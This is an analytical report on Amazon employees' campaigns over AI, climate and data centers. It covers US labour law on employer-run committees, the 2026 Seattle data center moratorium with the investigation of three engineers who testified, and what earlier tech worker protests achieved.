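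Management's best argument against a veto is that if a group could block a layoff without having to find the money elsewhere, executives would still answer to shareholders for a decision they hadn't made. Members would also be voting on their own jobs or their friends' jobs. That is a good reason to refuse the groups a veto, but not a good reason to refuse to consult them, because managers can hear their objections and still decide for themselves. Executives also have a personal interest in these decisions, and employees suffer most of the harm when executives decide badly.

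A purely advisory group can easily become a formality. Few of the managers in the Kaiser talks decided which technology the company bought, and some union members wondered who did. Kaiser's unions, which went on strike twice over the wider contract, also had leverage that Amazon's corporate staff lack. The AI agreement survived that dispute. The researchers think non-union companies could adapt the Kaiser model, but they question whether staff input would have much influence without some form of collective power.

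### The ban on company unions

Amazon could break the law by meeting this demand. Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act forbids an employer to "dominate or interfere with" a labour organisation or to support it financially. Congress passed the Act in 1935, when many companies were setting up unions they controlled to keep independent ones out. It therefore defined "labor organization" broadly enough to cover any employee committee that exists even partly for "dealing with" the employer over grievances, pay, hours or working conditions.

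The leading case involved Electromation, a non-union maker of electrical parts in Indiana with about 200 employees. According to the federal Seventh Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Electromation, Incorporated v. National Labor Relations Board* (1994), the company changed its attendance policy and replaced pay rises with lump sums, and 68 employees signed a protest. Management responded by creating five "action committees" on subjects such as absenteeism and pay. Employees volunteered on sign-up sheets, but management wrote the goals, chose the final members and paid them for their time.

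One committee at Electromation proposed a new attendance bonus. The company's controller rejected it as too expensive, so the members came up with a cheaper version. Before that version reached the company's president, the Teamsters union demanded recognition and the company pulled out of the committees. The NLRB found that Electromation had broken the law, even though it hadn't known about the union campaign when it set up the committees, and the court agreed. The NLRB objected that staff had the impression of a two-sided negotiation when the employer controlled the process.

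Amazon would be in a similar position if it answered a protest letter by appointing working groups. The D.C. Circuit's *T-Mobile USA, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2024) is an even closer parallel. T-Mobile had picked call centre staff for a body called T-Voice, which collected colleagues' complaints and passed them to management. The court upheld an NLRB order to disband it. The representatives' proposals on performance measures, training and equipment, including a request for 45 dual monitors, all counted as dealing with working conditions.

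An Amazon group on output targets or coding tools would be discussing very similar subjects. Spending most of its time on emissions wouldn't exempt it, because the law applies to a body that deals with working conditions "in whole or in part".

The usual penalty is mild for the employer, which the NLRB orders to disband the group and post a notice, but staff lose the group. The NLRB acts only after someone files a charge, which a union trying to organise Amazon might well do. The law could also become more lenient. In 2019 the NLRB cleared T-Voice because its representatives made proposals individually, but it reversed that decision after the court questioned the reasoning. Duane Morris' *NLRB Affirms in Precedential Decision* reports that the board now has a 3–1 Republican majority and can again set precedents.

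### Designs that would probably be lawful

The law restricts company-run groups that give advice more than those that make decisions. In *Crown Cork & Seal Co* (2001), the NLRB considered seven committees at a Texas can factory with about 150 workers. Production teams could stop the line, excuse absences and discipline their members. Another committee recommended changes to plant rules, including layoff procedures, and the plant manager couldn't remember ever overruling it.

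The NLRB ruled that these committees were not dealing with management because they were themselves management within their delegated powers. Senior managers still set limits, and they sent back a committee's proposed layoff procedure that took account of seniority. The final version did not treat seniority as a separate factor.

So Amazon would be at less legal risk if "significant ownership" meant real authority. But authority over layoffs, for example, could legally make the group's members managers, and they could then lose their right to unionise, because the Act doesn't protect supervisors or managers. Feldman's *Workplace Power and Collective Activity* recounts that the Supreme Court once treated a university's faculty as management because of the authority they exercised. The NLRB left open whether the can factory's committee members were supervisors.

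Amazon also couldn't count on the Crown Cork ruling to cover a few committees added to an ordinary hierarchy. The can factory in that case had run on its system since it opened. *In Name Only*, a law review comment, criticises the ruling as imprecise and suggests limiting it to similarly comprehensive schemes.

Other designs carry less legal risk:

- **Staff could form the group themselves.** In the NLRB's *Electromation, Inc* (1992), the board quotes Senator Robert Wagner, the Act's sponsor, as saying that an employer should possibly not be penalised for "merely suggesting" a committee. Helping to draft its rules is different. Amazon could let members of an independent group meet managers during paid hours.
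- **A union could choose the members**, as at Kaiser. Pennsylvania's group is outside this law altogether, because the Act doesn't cover state employees.
- **The group could stick to efficiency or quality** and not speak for other staff. That would leave out layoffs and workload.
- **Amazon could collect ideas through suggestion boxes or brainstorming sessions.** The NLRB has indicated that such one-way methods are not "dealing", but they give staff no ownership of anything.

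AECJ's earlier draft called for members "chosen by their peers", but that alone would not have solved the problem. Many of the company-run bodies that Congress wanted to ban in 1935 held elections. The employer's control over the group's structure and purpose also matters.

An independent group would suit the signers best, though it would have limited power. The NLRB's *Interfering with or dominating a union (Section 8(a)(2))* states that employers generally may not bargain or sign an agreement with a union that lacks majority support. Amazon could listen to a group that spoke for a small share of its staff, but could not safely sign a binding deal with that group on behalf of all staff.

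### What Amazon has set up

There is no public sign that Amazon has created the working groups or offered an alternative. The nearest equivalents are its staff surveys and its retail division's promise of a more collaborative approach to AI mandates. Managers may learn from both but still make the decisions themselves.

Amazon has experience with stronger bodies. Staff at several of its German warehouses have elected works councils, and the company works with them because German law requires it to.

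Microsoft took a different approach in the United States, announcing a partnership on AI in December 2023 with the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions. Redmond Channel Partner's *Labor Unions Team with Microsoft on AI Worker Rights* (2023) describes a plan to respect employees' union rights and give workers a voice in how AI develops. Working through independent unions avoids the problem that T-Mobile had, but it would be a much bigger change for Amazon, which trains front-line managers to resist unions. Amazon's employees can still press together for working groups, and US law generally protects non-managers who do so, even without a union.

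## The Seattle data center testimony and the retaliation complaint

By mid-2026 Amazon's leaders had shown little sign of accepting the letter's demands. In June members of AECJ took some of the same ideas to the Seattle City Council, which could make them law. Amazon began investigating three engineers who spoke there, and the engineers filed a civil rights complaint against the company.

### How the engineers came to the council

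AECJ had tried working through local institutions before it published the letter. In October 2025, AECJ and the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises Google staff, brought a resolution to MLK Labor, the federation of unions in the county around Seattle. The federation passed the resolution, which backed colleagues on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *AWU-CWA & AECJ Celebrate MLK Labor Resolution Supporting H-1B Workers* (2025).

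Data centers became an issue in Seattle in April 2026, when news broke that four companies had approached the city's public electricity utility about building five large ones. Amazon said it had no plans to build in the city. Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* puts the five projects' combined maximum demand at 369 megawatts, enough for about 300,000 homes. Field (2026), in *Amazon employees say they’re facing termination for backing data center limits*, cites a Seattle Times estimate that this was a third of the city's average electricity use and ten times what its existing data centers drew.

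MLK Labor passed its *Resolution on Data Centers and AI* in May. Many of its member unions build data centers, so they wanted conditions on construction and a say in decisions rather than a permanent ban. The resolution credits AECJ with ideas for making data centers more sustainable. It also describes a project that pipes waste heat from a downtown data center to an office tower across the street.

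The main events of 2026 came in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The proposals for five data centers become public |
| Early May | Council members announce that they will introduce a moratorium, a temporary halt on approving large data centers |
| 19 May | They introduce the bill |
| 3 June | Patrick Schloesser and Liesl Wigand address the land use committee, which backs the bill 5–0; Darius Irani addresses the committee that oversees the electricity utility |
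| 9 June | The full council passes the moratorium 9–0 |
| 10 June | Amazon questions the three engineers separately |
| 11 June | Mayor Katie Wilson signs the moratorium |
| 18 June | The engineers file their complaint |

The votes and the signing date come from the city's record, Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127447* (2026). Some coverage confuses the two votes. *‘Big Tech is desperate’* (Rogelberg, 2026), dated 5 June, reports that the council had already approved the moratorium, when only the committee had voted.

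### What the engineers asked for

Schloesser, who had worked at AWS for nearly six years, made the most detailed case. He set Amazon's plan to spend $200 billion in 2026 against its 30,000 corporate layoffs, and concluded that big technology companies were "desperate" to build computing capacity. That gave Seattle the leverage to demand something in return. He wanted:

- data centers that supply more renewable energy than they consume and provide storage for the grid
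- good construction jobs, and a tax on large layoffs to pay for city jobs
- "worker-led safety committees that report to the city" about risky AI tools
- an end to non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and shell companies in data center projects, as Quartz (2026) reports

Wigand, a senior software engineer, argued that local governments should work with the people affected to set the terms for construction. "Let's not let Big Tech burn Seattle to win the AI race," she said. Irani asked the city to make developers disclose who was behind each project and how much water and electricity it used. He also suggested requiring renewable energy and better cooling, and said that more data centers could lead to "a good future" if people kept control over them.

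Schloesser's clean power request is close to annual matching, so it is looser than the letter's demand for clean power at every hour, although the storage would help. His safety committees would answer to the city rather than sit inside Amazon like the letter's working groups, so staff could turn to them if management ignored their concerns. But federal labour law limits how far a city can regulate relations between private employers and their workers, so Seattle might not be able to require such committees.

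According to WIRED's report on the hearings, *Amazon Employees Show Up to City Council Meetings to Demand Limits*, the three argued for lasting rules, and none explicitly endorsed the moratorium. Labour organisers told the magazine they knew of no earlier case in which employees of a big technology company had called so publicly and explicitly for data center regulation.

Two more AECJ members spoke at later meetings, and Schloesser spoke again before the full council. He said he had gone public because he "got sick of feeling afraid to stand up for my values".

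### What the council decided

The moratorium stops the city from accepting or approving applications for data centers with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes, about the electrical load of 16,000 homes. The five proposals averaged nearly four times that capacity. Existing facilities can still expand by up to 20 megavolt-amperes, which protects the smaller sites that serve hospitals, universities and emergency call centers.

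It lasts 365 days, until June 2027, and the council can renew it for six months at a time. City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026) includes a work plan for the permanent rules. The electricity utility's proposals were due in July 2026 and the water utility's in October. Zoning proposals are due in January 2027 and a framework for community benefits in February, with a council decision on the zoning proposals due by March.

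The engineers almost certainly did not cause the moratorium. Seattle City Council's *Councilmembers introducing moratorium on data centers in Seattle* shows that council members had announced it about a month before the testimony. No member voted against it at either stage. More than 50 people testified, and Councilmember Eddie Lin, the bill's main sponsor, said the council had heard from tens of thousands of residents. The Urbanist found plenty of anger about large data centers even in a city that depends on the technology industry.

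They may have had more influence on the permanent rules. The work plan directs departments to consult unions and to consider labour standards, limits on fossil fuels for backup power, and public disclosure of energy and water use, with outside checks. This resembles what AECJ members asked for, but MLK Labor had already called for a union role in May, and disclosure is an obvious thing for a city to want. If the final rules include something unusual from the testimony, such as a tax on layoffs, that would be much better evidence of AECJ's influence.

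Seattle was also following other places. A Seattle Times report that Currier quotes on his blog says more than 70 American cities and counties already had temporary or permanent bans. The Next Web reports 833 active campaign groups in 49 states and says they blocked or delayed 75 projects in the first three months of 2026. In Monterey Park, California, 86% of voters backed a permanent ban the day before the engineers spoke.

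The Seattle Times opinion piece *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) calls the decision symbolic politics with real costs. For Amazon, the moratorium was largely symbolic. The company had no project in Seattle to lose, and all five proposals together came to less than a third of the 1.2 gigawatts it added worldwide in the last three months of 2025. Developers can also build outside the city limits. The moratorium did have a practical effect for Seattle's electricity customers, because the proposals would have added a great deal of demand to their grid.

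Local opposition does not always stop construction. According to Rogelberg, officials in Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a $16 billion data center for OpenAI and Oracle, but the developer sued, the township settled, and the project went ahead.

### The meetings on 10 June

Human resources emailed Irani on 9 June, the day of the council's vote, with an appointment the next day about a "confidential" matter. Schloesser told Field that he got a Zoom call without warning, less than half an hour before he was to present months of work to dozens of colleagues. Both said the questioner seemed to want an admission of wrongdoing. Irani said the questioner also asked him about other Amazon employees who had attended the hearings.

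The questioner said he was looking into a concern someone had raised about the testimony, according to *Amazon Workers Say Data Center Testimony Prompted HR Calls* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. The engineers heard that the investigation might take one or two weeks. Dave's *3 Amazon Workers Say They're Under Investigation for Speaking Out* reports that Amazon also directed them to a registration form for speakers, which they thought did not apply to personal comments.

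Amazon agrees that it investigated the engineers but disputes the reason. On the day of the testimony, spokesperson Margaret Callahan said the company respected "our colleagues' right to voice their opinions". After the complaint, she said Amazon had looked more closely at how the engineers presented themselves and how others received their comments, and that they might have spoken "in their capacity as Amazonians" instead of for themselves. She said Amazon was applying its policy as it would to anyone else, and might or might not take action.

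The two sides also disagree about whether Amazon threatened to fire anyone. AECJ said that all three engineers heard that the investigation could end in dismissal, while the Bloomberg report says that only one did. Amazon told GeekWire that it made no threat and that the subject came up in answer to a direct question. It also told The Spokesman-Review that it had no plans to fire the engineers. These accounts are partly compatible. If an engineer asked whether he could lose his job and was told yes, he could fairly say that he left the meeting afraid of being fired, even though Amazon did not raise the subject.

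### Whether Seattle's law protects them

Seattle's Fair Employment Practices Ordinance forbids private employers from discriminating against workers over their political ideology. MLK Labor's *Resolution in Support of Workers’ Political Speech about AI without Retaliation* (2026), passed in support of the engineers on the day they complained, dates the protection to 1973. The ordinance defines political ideology broadly to include ideas about what government should do, membership in a political group, and related conduct that does not interfere with a person's work.

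Testimony to a city council about what the city should regulate fits that definition well. Amazon has not publicly argued otherwise. The engineers say they testified on their own time and used public information, which would help them show that the testimony did not interfere with their jobs.

They may find it harder to show that Amazon treated them worse as employees, because the company has announced no punishment. In their complaint, they rely on the investigation and on compulsory meetings in which they say they "experienced intimidation and surveillance during their workday". A short, neutral inquiry would be easy to defend, because an employer needs some way to find out whether a worker broke a rule. Repeated questions, and questions about which colleagues attended a public hearing, are harder to defend because they could discourage others from speaking even if Amazon never disciplines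 anyone.

The complaint also depends on why Amazon investigated the engineers. Investigating them because they favoured regulation would be political discrimination. If Amazon investigated because they appeared to speak for the company, its reason would be lawful on its face, and the city would have to decide whether it was the real one.

The engineers' lawyers weaken their case slightly by saying that the three "made no mention of their employer". Schloesser named Amazon's spending plan and then referred to "the leaders at my company". All the speakers also identified themselves as members of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, so anyone listening could guess where they worked.

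People can reveal where they work without speaking for their employer. Each engineer began by saying they were proud to live in a city that protects employees from retaliation by their employers. An official spokesperson would have no reason to begin that way. Schloesser then criticised the company's leaders for laying people off. Listeners could easily have concluded that he worked for Amazon, but they were unlikely to think he was representing it.

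How others received the comments, which Callahan cited, is also a weak basis for discipline because the engineers could not control it. Rogelberg's headline said that "Amazon engineers" were calling out the company, which was news because they were not speaking for the company.

Amazon's wider communications policy, as Fortune described it in 2020, requires staff to get approval before speaking publicly about the company's business. Schloesser's remark about capital spending comes closer to breaking that rule. But if Amazon relied on it, employees would need the company's permission to discuss its business with their own elected representatives, which would restrict political activity much more directly than a ban on posing as a spokesperson.

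The two other Amazon employees who spoke had received no notice of an investigation by 18 June. This helps Amazon's case a little, since it suggests the company was not pursuing everyone who held these views. It also raises doubts about consistency, because Field reports that all five identified themselves in the same way. Amazon could explain the difference by pointing to what each person said. The best evidence of consistency would be its records of past cases, especially any in which employees praised data centers or AI at a public meeting without prior approval. If Amazon took no action against them, its claim to apply the policy consistently would be hard to believe.

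The Seattle Office for Civil Rights has to investigate the complaint and decide whether the allegations have a reasonable basis. According to GeekWire, the possible remedies include damages, back pay and reinstatement, though back pay and reinstatement would matter only if Amazon dismissed the engineers or cut their pay. A finding in the engineers' favour could still help other workers, because it would show that an employer can break the ordinance before it disciplines anyone.

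No outcome has been reported for either Amazon's investigation or the city's. In a Financial Times report of 22 November 2026, Rosner-Uddin mentions the complaint but gives no outcome, and still describes Irani as an Amazon engineer. Amazon's inquiry was supposed to take two weeks at most, so the company has probably finished or dropped it without telling the public.

### What federal law would offer

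Workers in most American cities could not have brought this complaint. The constitutional right to free speech restrains governments, so it generally does not stop a private company from firing someone for an opinion. Federal discrimination law covers characteristics such as race, sex and religion, but not political views. Most private employees work "at will", which means that an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. A few places forbid employers from firing people for political reasons. California, for example, bars employers from controlling their workers' political activities. Abby Lawlor, a lawyer for AECJ, calls Seattle "one of just a few jurisdictions" with such a ban.

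Elsewhere, the engineers' best protection would have been the National Labor Relations Act, which covers non-managers who act together on issues that affect them as workers. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this protection can extend to political appeals outside the workplace. But it also said that an appeal can be too weakly connected to workers' interests as employees to be protected.

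Under that limit, some of the Seattle testimony would support a stronger claim than the rest. Schloesser would have a reasonable claim, because his proposals for worker-led committees and a tax on layoffs concern jobs and working life. Irani's request for disclosure of water use has much less to do with his working conditions as an engineer, and Wigand's argument for local control would also support a weaker claim. Seattle's ordinance doesn't require any of them to show a connection to work, so it suits testimony about the environment much better.

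The federal law also depends on a single agency, the NLRB, because employees normally cannot sue an employer for breaking it and must ask the agency to take up the case. The letter's signers complained that Amazon was trying to have the agency declared unconstitutional. Amazon sued the NLRB in a federal court in Texas in September 2024, during a dispute over whether it had to bargain with a union at its Staten Island warehouse. It argued that the president has too little power to remove the agency's members and judges, and that the agency wrongly acts as both prosecutor and judge.

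Amazon's appeal in that case failed on a procedural point, and the appeals court did not rule on the constitutional argument. In August 2025 the same court accepted part of a similar argument from SpaceX and two other employers, finding that the limits on removing NLRB members and judges were probably unconstitutional. It kept the agency's cases against those companies on hold. The current status of Amazon's lawsuit is unclear.

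The NLRB still operates. Even if Amazon ultimately won on the removal of officials, the agency might survive, because a court could keep it and let the president dismiss its members freely. Employees would then depend on an agency more closely tied to the president. None of this affects the Seattle complaint, because the city enforces its own ordinance.

### From Seattle to Congress

In its Data Center Commitment of October 2026, Amazon promised more than $1 billion over five years for communities where it builds data centers. That is about $200 million a year, or less than 0.1% of what Amazon plans to invest in 2026. The money could still make a real difference in a small town.

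Amazon also said it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with local officials. This may matter more than the money, because an official who has signed one may be unable to tell residents which company wants to build or how much power and water it needs, so people learn the details when it is almost too late to object. Four months earlier, Schloesser had asked for an end to both these agreements and shell companies. The reported pledge covers only the agreements, so a developer could still hide its identity behind a company with an unfamiliar name.

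Schloesser's testimony probably did not cause the change. Amazon had a much stronger commercial reason to act, because Microsoft and Google had already strengthened their own promises on transparency and opponents were delaying projects across the country. The AECJ members added criticism from inside the company, and Amazon's investigation gave that criticism far more publicity than a few minutes at a public hearing normally gets.

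On its campaign page, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice lists Amazon's promise on NDAs beside the Seattle moratorium, a city ban on "surveillance pricing" (using data about customers to set what they pay) in grocery shops, and new Californian laws against workplace surveillance. The group writes that "we've been on that journey", which is not quite a claim to have caused them. This wording is fair for the moratorium, since members took part in the hearings, but the page gives no evidence of what the group did for the pricing ban or the Californian laws. The group goes further in an invitation lower on the page, where it promises to share "our recent wins impacting AI policy".

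The invitation was to an event on 14 November called "A Foot in the Door: How Amazon Workers Can Influence AI Policy". AECJ held it in Seattle and streamed it elsewhere, hoping to recruit people for its next campaigns. Rosner-Uddin reports that the group now has more than 1,000 members and that some had recently handed out leaflets in Seattle, where Amazon has about 50,000 office staff. Membership had grown in recent months as more of those staff came to see AI as a threat to their jobs. One senior employee told him that questioning Amazon's direction had become taboo inside the company.

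AECJ also hoped to benefit from the November midterm elections, in which several Democrats had promised tighter control of data center construction. Eliza Pan, its co-director and a former Amazon program manager, told Rosner-Uddin that efforts to restrain OpenAI and Anthropic should cover Amazon too. The demand is reasonable because Amazon builds much of the computing capacity used in the AI race, and rules written only for the companies that train the best-known models might not cover it.

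AECJ says that "multiple members of Congress" have contacted it about its members' experiences at work. It has not named the lawmakers or connected the conversations to any bill or hearing. The conversations are evidence that politicians want to hear from Amazon's staff, which the signers could not show in 2025, but they do not yet show that AECJ has changed federal policy.

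## What earlier employee protests achieved

In the 2025 letter, the signers told Amazon's leaders that "Workers have guided Amazon to a better path before". Their best example is the Climate Pledge of September 2019, which Amazon announced the day before a planned staff walkout. Employees at other technology companies have won concessions too, though some of these did not last.

### The campaign before the Climate Pledge

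When AECJ formed in late 2018, Amazon did not publish its carbon footprint and had no overall deadline for cutting it. Many of Amazon's office staff receive part of their pay in shares, which lets them put proposals to other shareholders. In December 2018, 28 current and former employees co-filed a resolution asking the board to report publicly on how Amazon was preparing for climate change and reducing its dependence on fossil fuels. They pointed out that Google, UPS, Walmart and Target had already reported on their plans.

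In April 2019, the employees followed the resolution with an open letter to the board and Jeff Bezos, then chief executive. More than 3,500 people signed within 48 hours, according to Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Thousands of Amazon Employees Sign Open Letter Asking for a Company-Wide Plan*, and the total eventually passed 8,700. They signed by name and included a vice-president and several directors, as Gizmodo's *6,000 Amazon Employees, Including a VP and Directors* reports.

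The board opposed the resolution. In its proxy statement to shareholders, Amazon agreed that the subject was important but argued that it was "already doing this". The resolution lost in May with 31% of the votes, excluding abstentions, but did much better than a 2017 proposal to link executives' pay to sustainability, which GeekWire notes had won less than 5%. The two largest firms that advise investors on how to vote backed the employees. The employees calculated that they would have had 41% without Bezos's shares.

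The order of events matters for deciding who deserves credit for the pledge:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About early 2017 | Amazon starts to map its carbon footprint, by its own account |
| December 2018 | Employees file their resolution |
| 18 February 2019 | Amazon announces Shipment Zero, a goal of making half its shipments net zero by 2030, and promises to publish its footprint and "related goals" that year |
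| April 2019 | Employees publish their letter |
| May 2019 | Shareholders reject the resolution |
| 9 September 2019 | Employees announce a walkout |
| 19 September 2019 | Bezos announces the Climate Pledge |
| 20 September 2019 | Employees walk out as part of a global climate strike |
| 23 September 2019 | The United Nations holds a climate summit in New York |

### Who deserves credit for the pledge

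On its home page, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice (AECJ) claims that "we won the Climate Pledge when thousands of us walked out". Amazon announced the pledge the day before the walkout, so only the threat of a walkout could have influenced it.

Even the threat of a walkout probably had little effect on what Amazon pledged. The pledge included an order for 100,000 electric vans from Rivian, a manufacturer in which Amazon had already invested $440 million. Amazon could hardly have planned all this in the ten days after the employees announced their walkout. The walkout may have affected when Amazon announced the pledge, but so may the UN summit, which took place four days after the announcement.

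Some evidence suggests that Amazon's climate plans predated the employee pressure. In its Shipment Zero announcement, Amazon wrote that it had spent the past two years building a scientific model of its carbon footprint. If so, the work began well before the employees filed their resolution. Amazon had also promised in February to publish its footprint and new goals by the end of the year, so it was due to make some kind of climate announcement even without the walkout.

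But measuring emissions does not commit a company to publishing or cutting them. Amazon had resisted investors' requests for environmental information for years, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon, Facing Pressure, Agrees to New Environmental Disclosures* (2019), and it agreed to publish its footprint about two months after its staff filed a resolution. AECJ says that Amazon then asked the employees to withdraw the resolution. If that is right, Amazon saw Shipment Zero at least partly as a response to the employees.

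The group's history gets the order of events wrong, which slightly weakens this argument. In *Who We Are*, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice describes Shipment Zero as a response to the letter and its 8,700 signatures, but Amazon announced the goal about two months before the employees published the letter. Business Insider reported that a draft was already circulating among staff in February, so Amazon's leaders may have known the letter was coming, though they could not have known how many people would sign.

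Other groups were pressing Amazon at the same time. In December 2018, As You Sow, which promotes shareholder proposals, published one asking the company to adopt a climate policy with goals. Greenpeace criticised Amazon's data centers in Virginia in February 2019. That August, Bezos and nearly 200 other business leaders signed a statement promising to consider workers and communities as well as shareholders. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Jeff Bezos expanded Amazon’s climate change pledge. His workers want more* (2019) thought Bezos would have to show that he meant it.

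Journalists at the time mostly credited the employees. Trellis's *How employee activists inspired Amazon's Climate Pledge* gives them "a major role", and Scientific American's *Amazon Workers Win Climate Dispute* says they triggered Amazon's action. Both seem to rely largely on the same sequence of events, so their agreement adds little evidence. Internal drafts of the pledge from before and after December 2018 would be much better evidence, but none are public.

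The employees probably made Amazon set a climate target sooner, and a more ambitious one, than it would have otherwise. They had nine months to influence the pledge, they had embarrassed the board in a shareholder vote, and outside investors had failed to get as much on their own. It is less likely that Amazon set a target only because of them, since its competitors were already publishing theirs.

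### What the employees got, and what lasted

Amazon gave the employees part of what they wanted:

| Demand in 2019 | Amazon's answer in 2019 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net-zero emissions by 2030 | Net zero by 2040 | The date stands, but emissions in 2025 were 58% above 2019 |
| 100% renewable energy by 2030 | Agreed | Amazon reports 100%, using annual matching |
| A public account of its climate impact and plans | Published its carbon footprint for the first time | Amazon still publishes it every year |
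| No custom AWS tools for oil and gas extraction | Refused | AWS still markets its services to the industry |

Disclosure has been the most reliable gain. The signers of the 2025 letter could cite the rise in Amazon's emissions only because the company had been publishing them since 2019. Amazon had not been publishing its footprint before then, so this part of the announcement was a real change, although Bruno Sarda, who ran the North American arm of the disclosure organisation CDP, argued at the time that the pledge was unnecessary because companies already had a system for reporting and reducing emissions.

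Amazon has kept its other promises less well. It quietly dropped Shipment Zero by 2023. The signers' claim that workers have guided Amazon to "a better path" is therefore fair if it means that the company became more open and set a public target, but too generous if it means that workers put Amazon on a path of falling emissions.

Bezos rejected the oil and gas demand on the day he announced the pledge. Six years later, the AI letter made almost the same demand.

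### The dismissals of 2020

In the months after the pledge, Amazon warned AECJ members that it could fire them for speaking publicly about the company. More than 300 employees responded in January 2020 by publishing criticism under their own names and job titles. Amazon said it would not let employees "publicly disparage or misrepresent the company" (Ortutay, 2020, *Hundreds of Amazon workers challenge company on climate practices*). The protesters presumably hoped Amazon would find it much harder to punish 300 people than two or three.

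In April 2020 Amazon fired two of the group's founders, the designers Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa. They had criticised the company's treatment of warehouse workers during the pandemic and tried to bring warehouse and office staff together. Amazon said they had repeatedly broken internal policies. A union, UFCW 21, filed a charge with the NLRB on their behalf.

The NLRB found in April 2021 that the dismissals were illegal, which was a decision to bring a case, not a final ruling. Axios' *Amazon settles with fired tech workers who criticized company* (2021) reports that the agency told Amazon it would accuse the company of unfair labour practices unless it settled.

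Amazon settled with the two women in September 2021, shortly before a hearing. They said Amazon would pay their lost wages and post a notice telling tech and warehouse workers nationwide that it could not fire them for organising. ABC 17 News' *Amazon settles case with former employees who claim they were illegally fired* (2021) reports that Amazon did not admit liability. Amazon also avoided a trial that would have examined how it treated its employees and, according to NECN, could have ended with an order to rehire the women.

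The settlement was a legal success for Cunningham and Costa, but it took almost a year and a half, and by then AECJ had lost two of its most experienced organisers inside the company. Even an employee with a strong case could reasonably decide not to take the same risk. This helps explain why AECJ promised anonymity to the people who signed its AI letter, and why the investigation of three engineers in Seattle alarmed its members in 2026.

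### The 2023 walkout

AECJ organised another walkout on 31 May 2023, together with a group of employees who wanted to keep working remotely. Amazon had just cut 27,000 jobs and ordered most office staff back for at least three days a week. The protesters wanted the company to put climate impact at the centre of its decisions and let teams choose where they worked.

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Walk out to say enough is enough!* lists 2,153 pledges to join the walkout, slightly more than in 2019. Of the 2,153 pledges, 1,002 were in Seattle, where organisers estimated turnout at about 900 and Amazon estimated it at about 300, according to KUOW's *Hundreds of Amazon employees walk out over company's carbon footprint*.

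Amazon conceded nothing. *‘Listen to your employees’* (Day and Soper, 2023) reports that the company's spokesperson defended the office policy and repeated the 2040 target. In September 2024 Amazon tightened the policy, ordering office staff back five days a week from January 2025.

The protest failed even though it drew about as many pledges as in 2019. This time Amazon faced no shareholder vote on the employees' demands and had just shown that it was willing to cut staff. An even larger protest had already failed, so numbers alone were not enough. AECJ wrote that the company's leaders had barely acknowledged petitions backed by more than 30,000 employees, over three times as many as signed the 2019 climate letter.

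### Google and Project Maven

The most successful protest at another company began in 2018, when Google employees learned that their company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage in a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees, nearly 5% of the staff of Google's parent company, signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned, and hundreds of academics supported the protest.

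The employees won nearly everything they had asked for within about two months. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

Conceding cost Google little immediate revenue, which helped the protesters. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million to Google at first, although the company hoped for much more military work later. Google was also competing hard for AI researchers, many of whom could easily find another job.

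Project Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir, so the protest changed Google's role more than the Pentagon's capabilities. The policy that employees had won was voluntary, and management could change it without asking them. In February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it, Google removed the section of its principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance. The company argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

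Similar protests failed even when conditions seemed good. In February 2019, Microsoft employees objected to a US Army contract for augmented-reality headsets, which they said was "designed to help people kill" (Colvin, 2020, *Amazon's activist employees are sowing the seeds of unionization*). Their demand was narrow and the job market was strong, but Microsoft kept the contract.

Amazon staff had made a similar demand in 2018, when they asked Bezos to stop selling the Rekognition facial recognition software to government agencies. Their allies included the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, which had helped deliver more than 150,000 petition signatures and a letter from nearly 70 groups. Amazon kept selling the software to police for two more years, arguing in its 2019 proxy statement that the possibility of misuse was no reason to withhold a useful product.

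Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software in June 2020, during the national protests over the killing of George Floyd. Those protests explain the timing much better than the employees' earlier letter does. The letter may have made the risks more familiar to Amazon's leaders, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced them.

### Contracts with Israel

Employees have had less success against Project Nimbus, the cloud contract that Google and Amazon share with the Israeli government. In October 2021, more than 90 Google workers and more than 300 Amazon workers published an anonymous letter asking both companies to withdraw, but neither did.

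Google employees protested again in April 2024 with sit-ins at offices in New York and California. Google fired about 50 people, by the organisers' count, including some who said they had only watched. The contract continued, and was worth far more than Google's initial work on Maven.

The campaign at Microsoft achieved more. Employees there wanted the company to end all its contracts with the Israeli military, and their petition gathered more than a thousand signatures, well under 1% of the workforce. They held a vigil, interrupted company events and, in August 2025, occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The company fired several of them.

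That same month, The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and in September cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It continued its other work with the Israeli military.

Smith credited the newspaper's reporting. The journalists gave Microsoft specific evidence, which the petition could not, that a customer might be breaking its rules against mass surveillance of civilians. But staff protests had kept the subject in the news for months, and without them Microsoft might have handled a single newspaper story more quietly. The employees probably contributed to the result, and dismissing them evidently did not stop the company from acting on a narrower version of their complaint.

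This case is relevant to the AI letter because AWS has similar rules for its customers. The signers asked Amazon to stop helping to "surveil civilians in Gaza", but they did not argue that a named customer had broken a particular rule. Evidence of such a violation might be more persuasive than more signatures.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 technology workers asked their employers to support another company, Anthropic, in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon threatened to blacklist the company.

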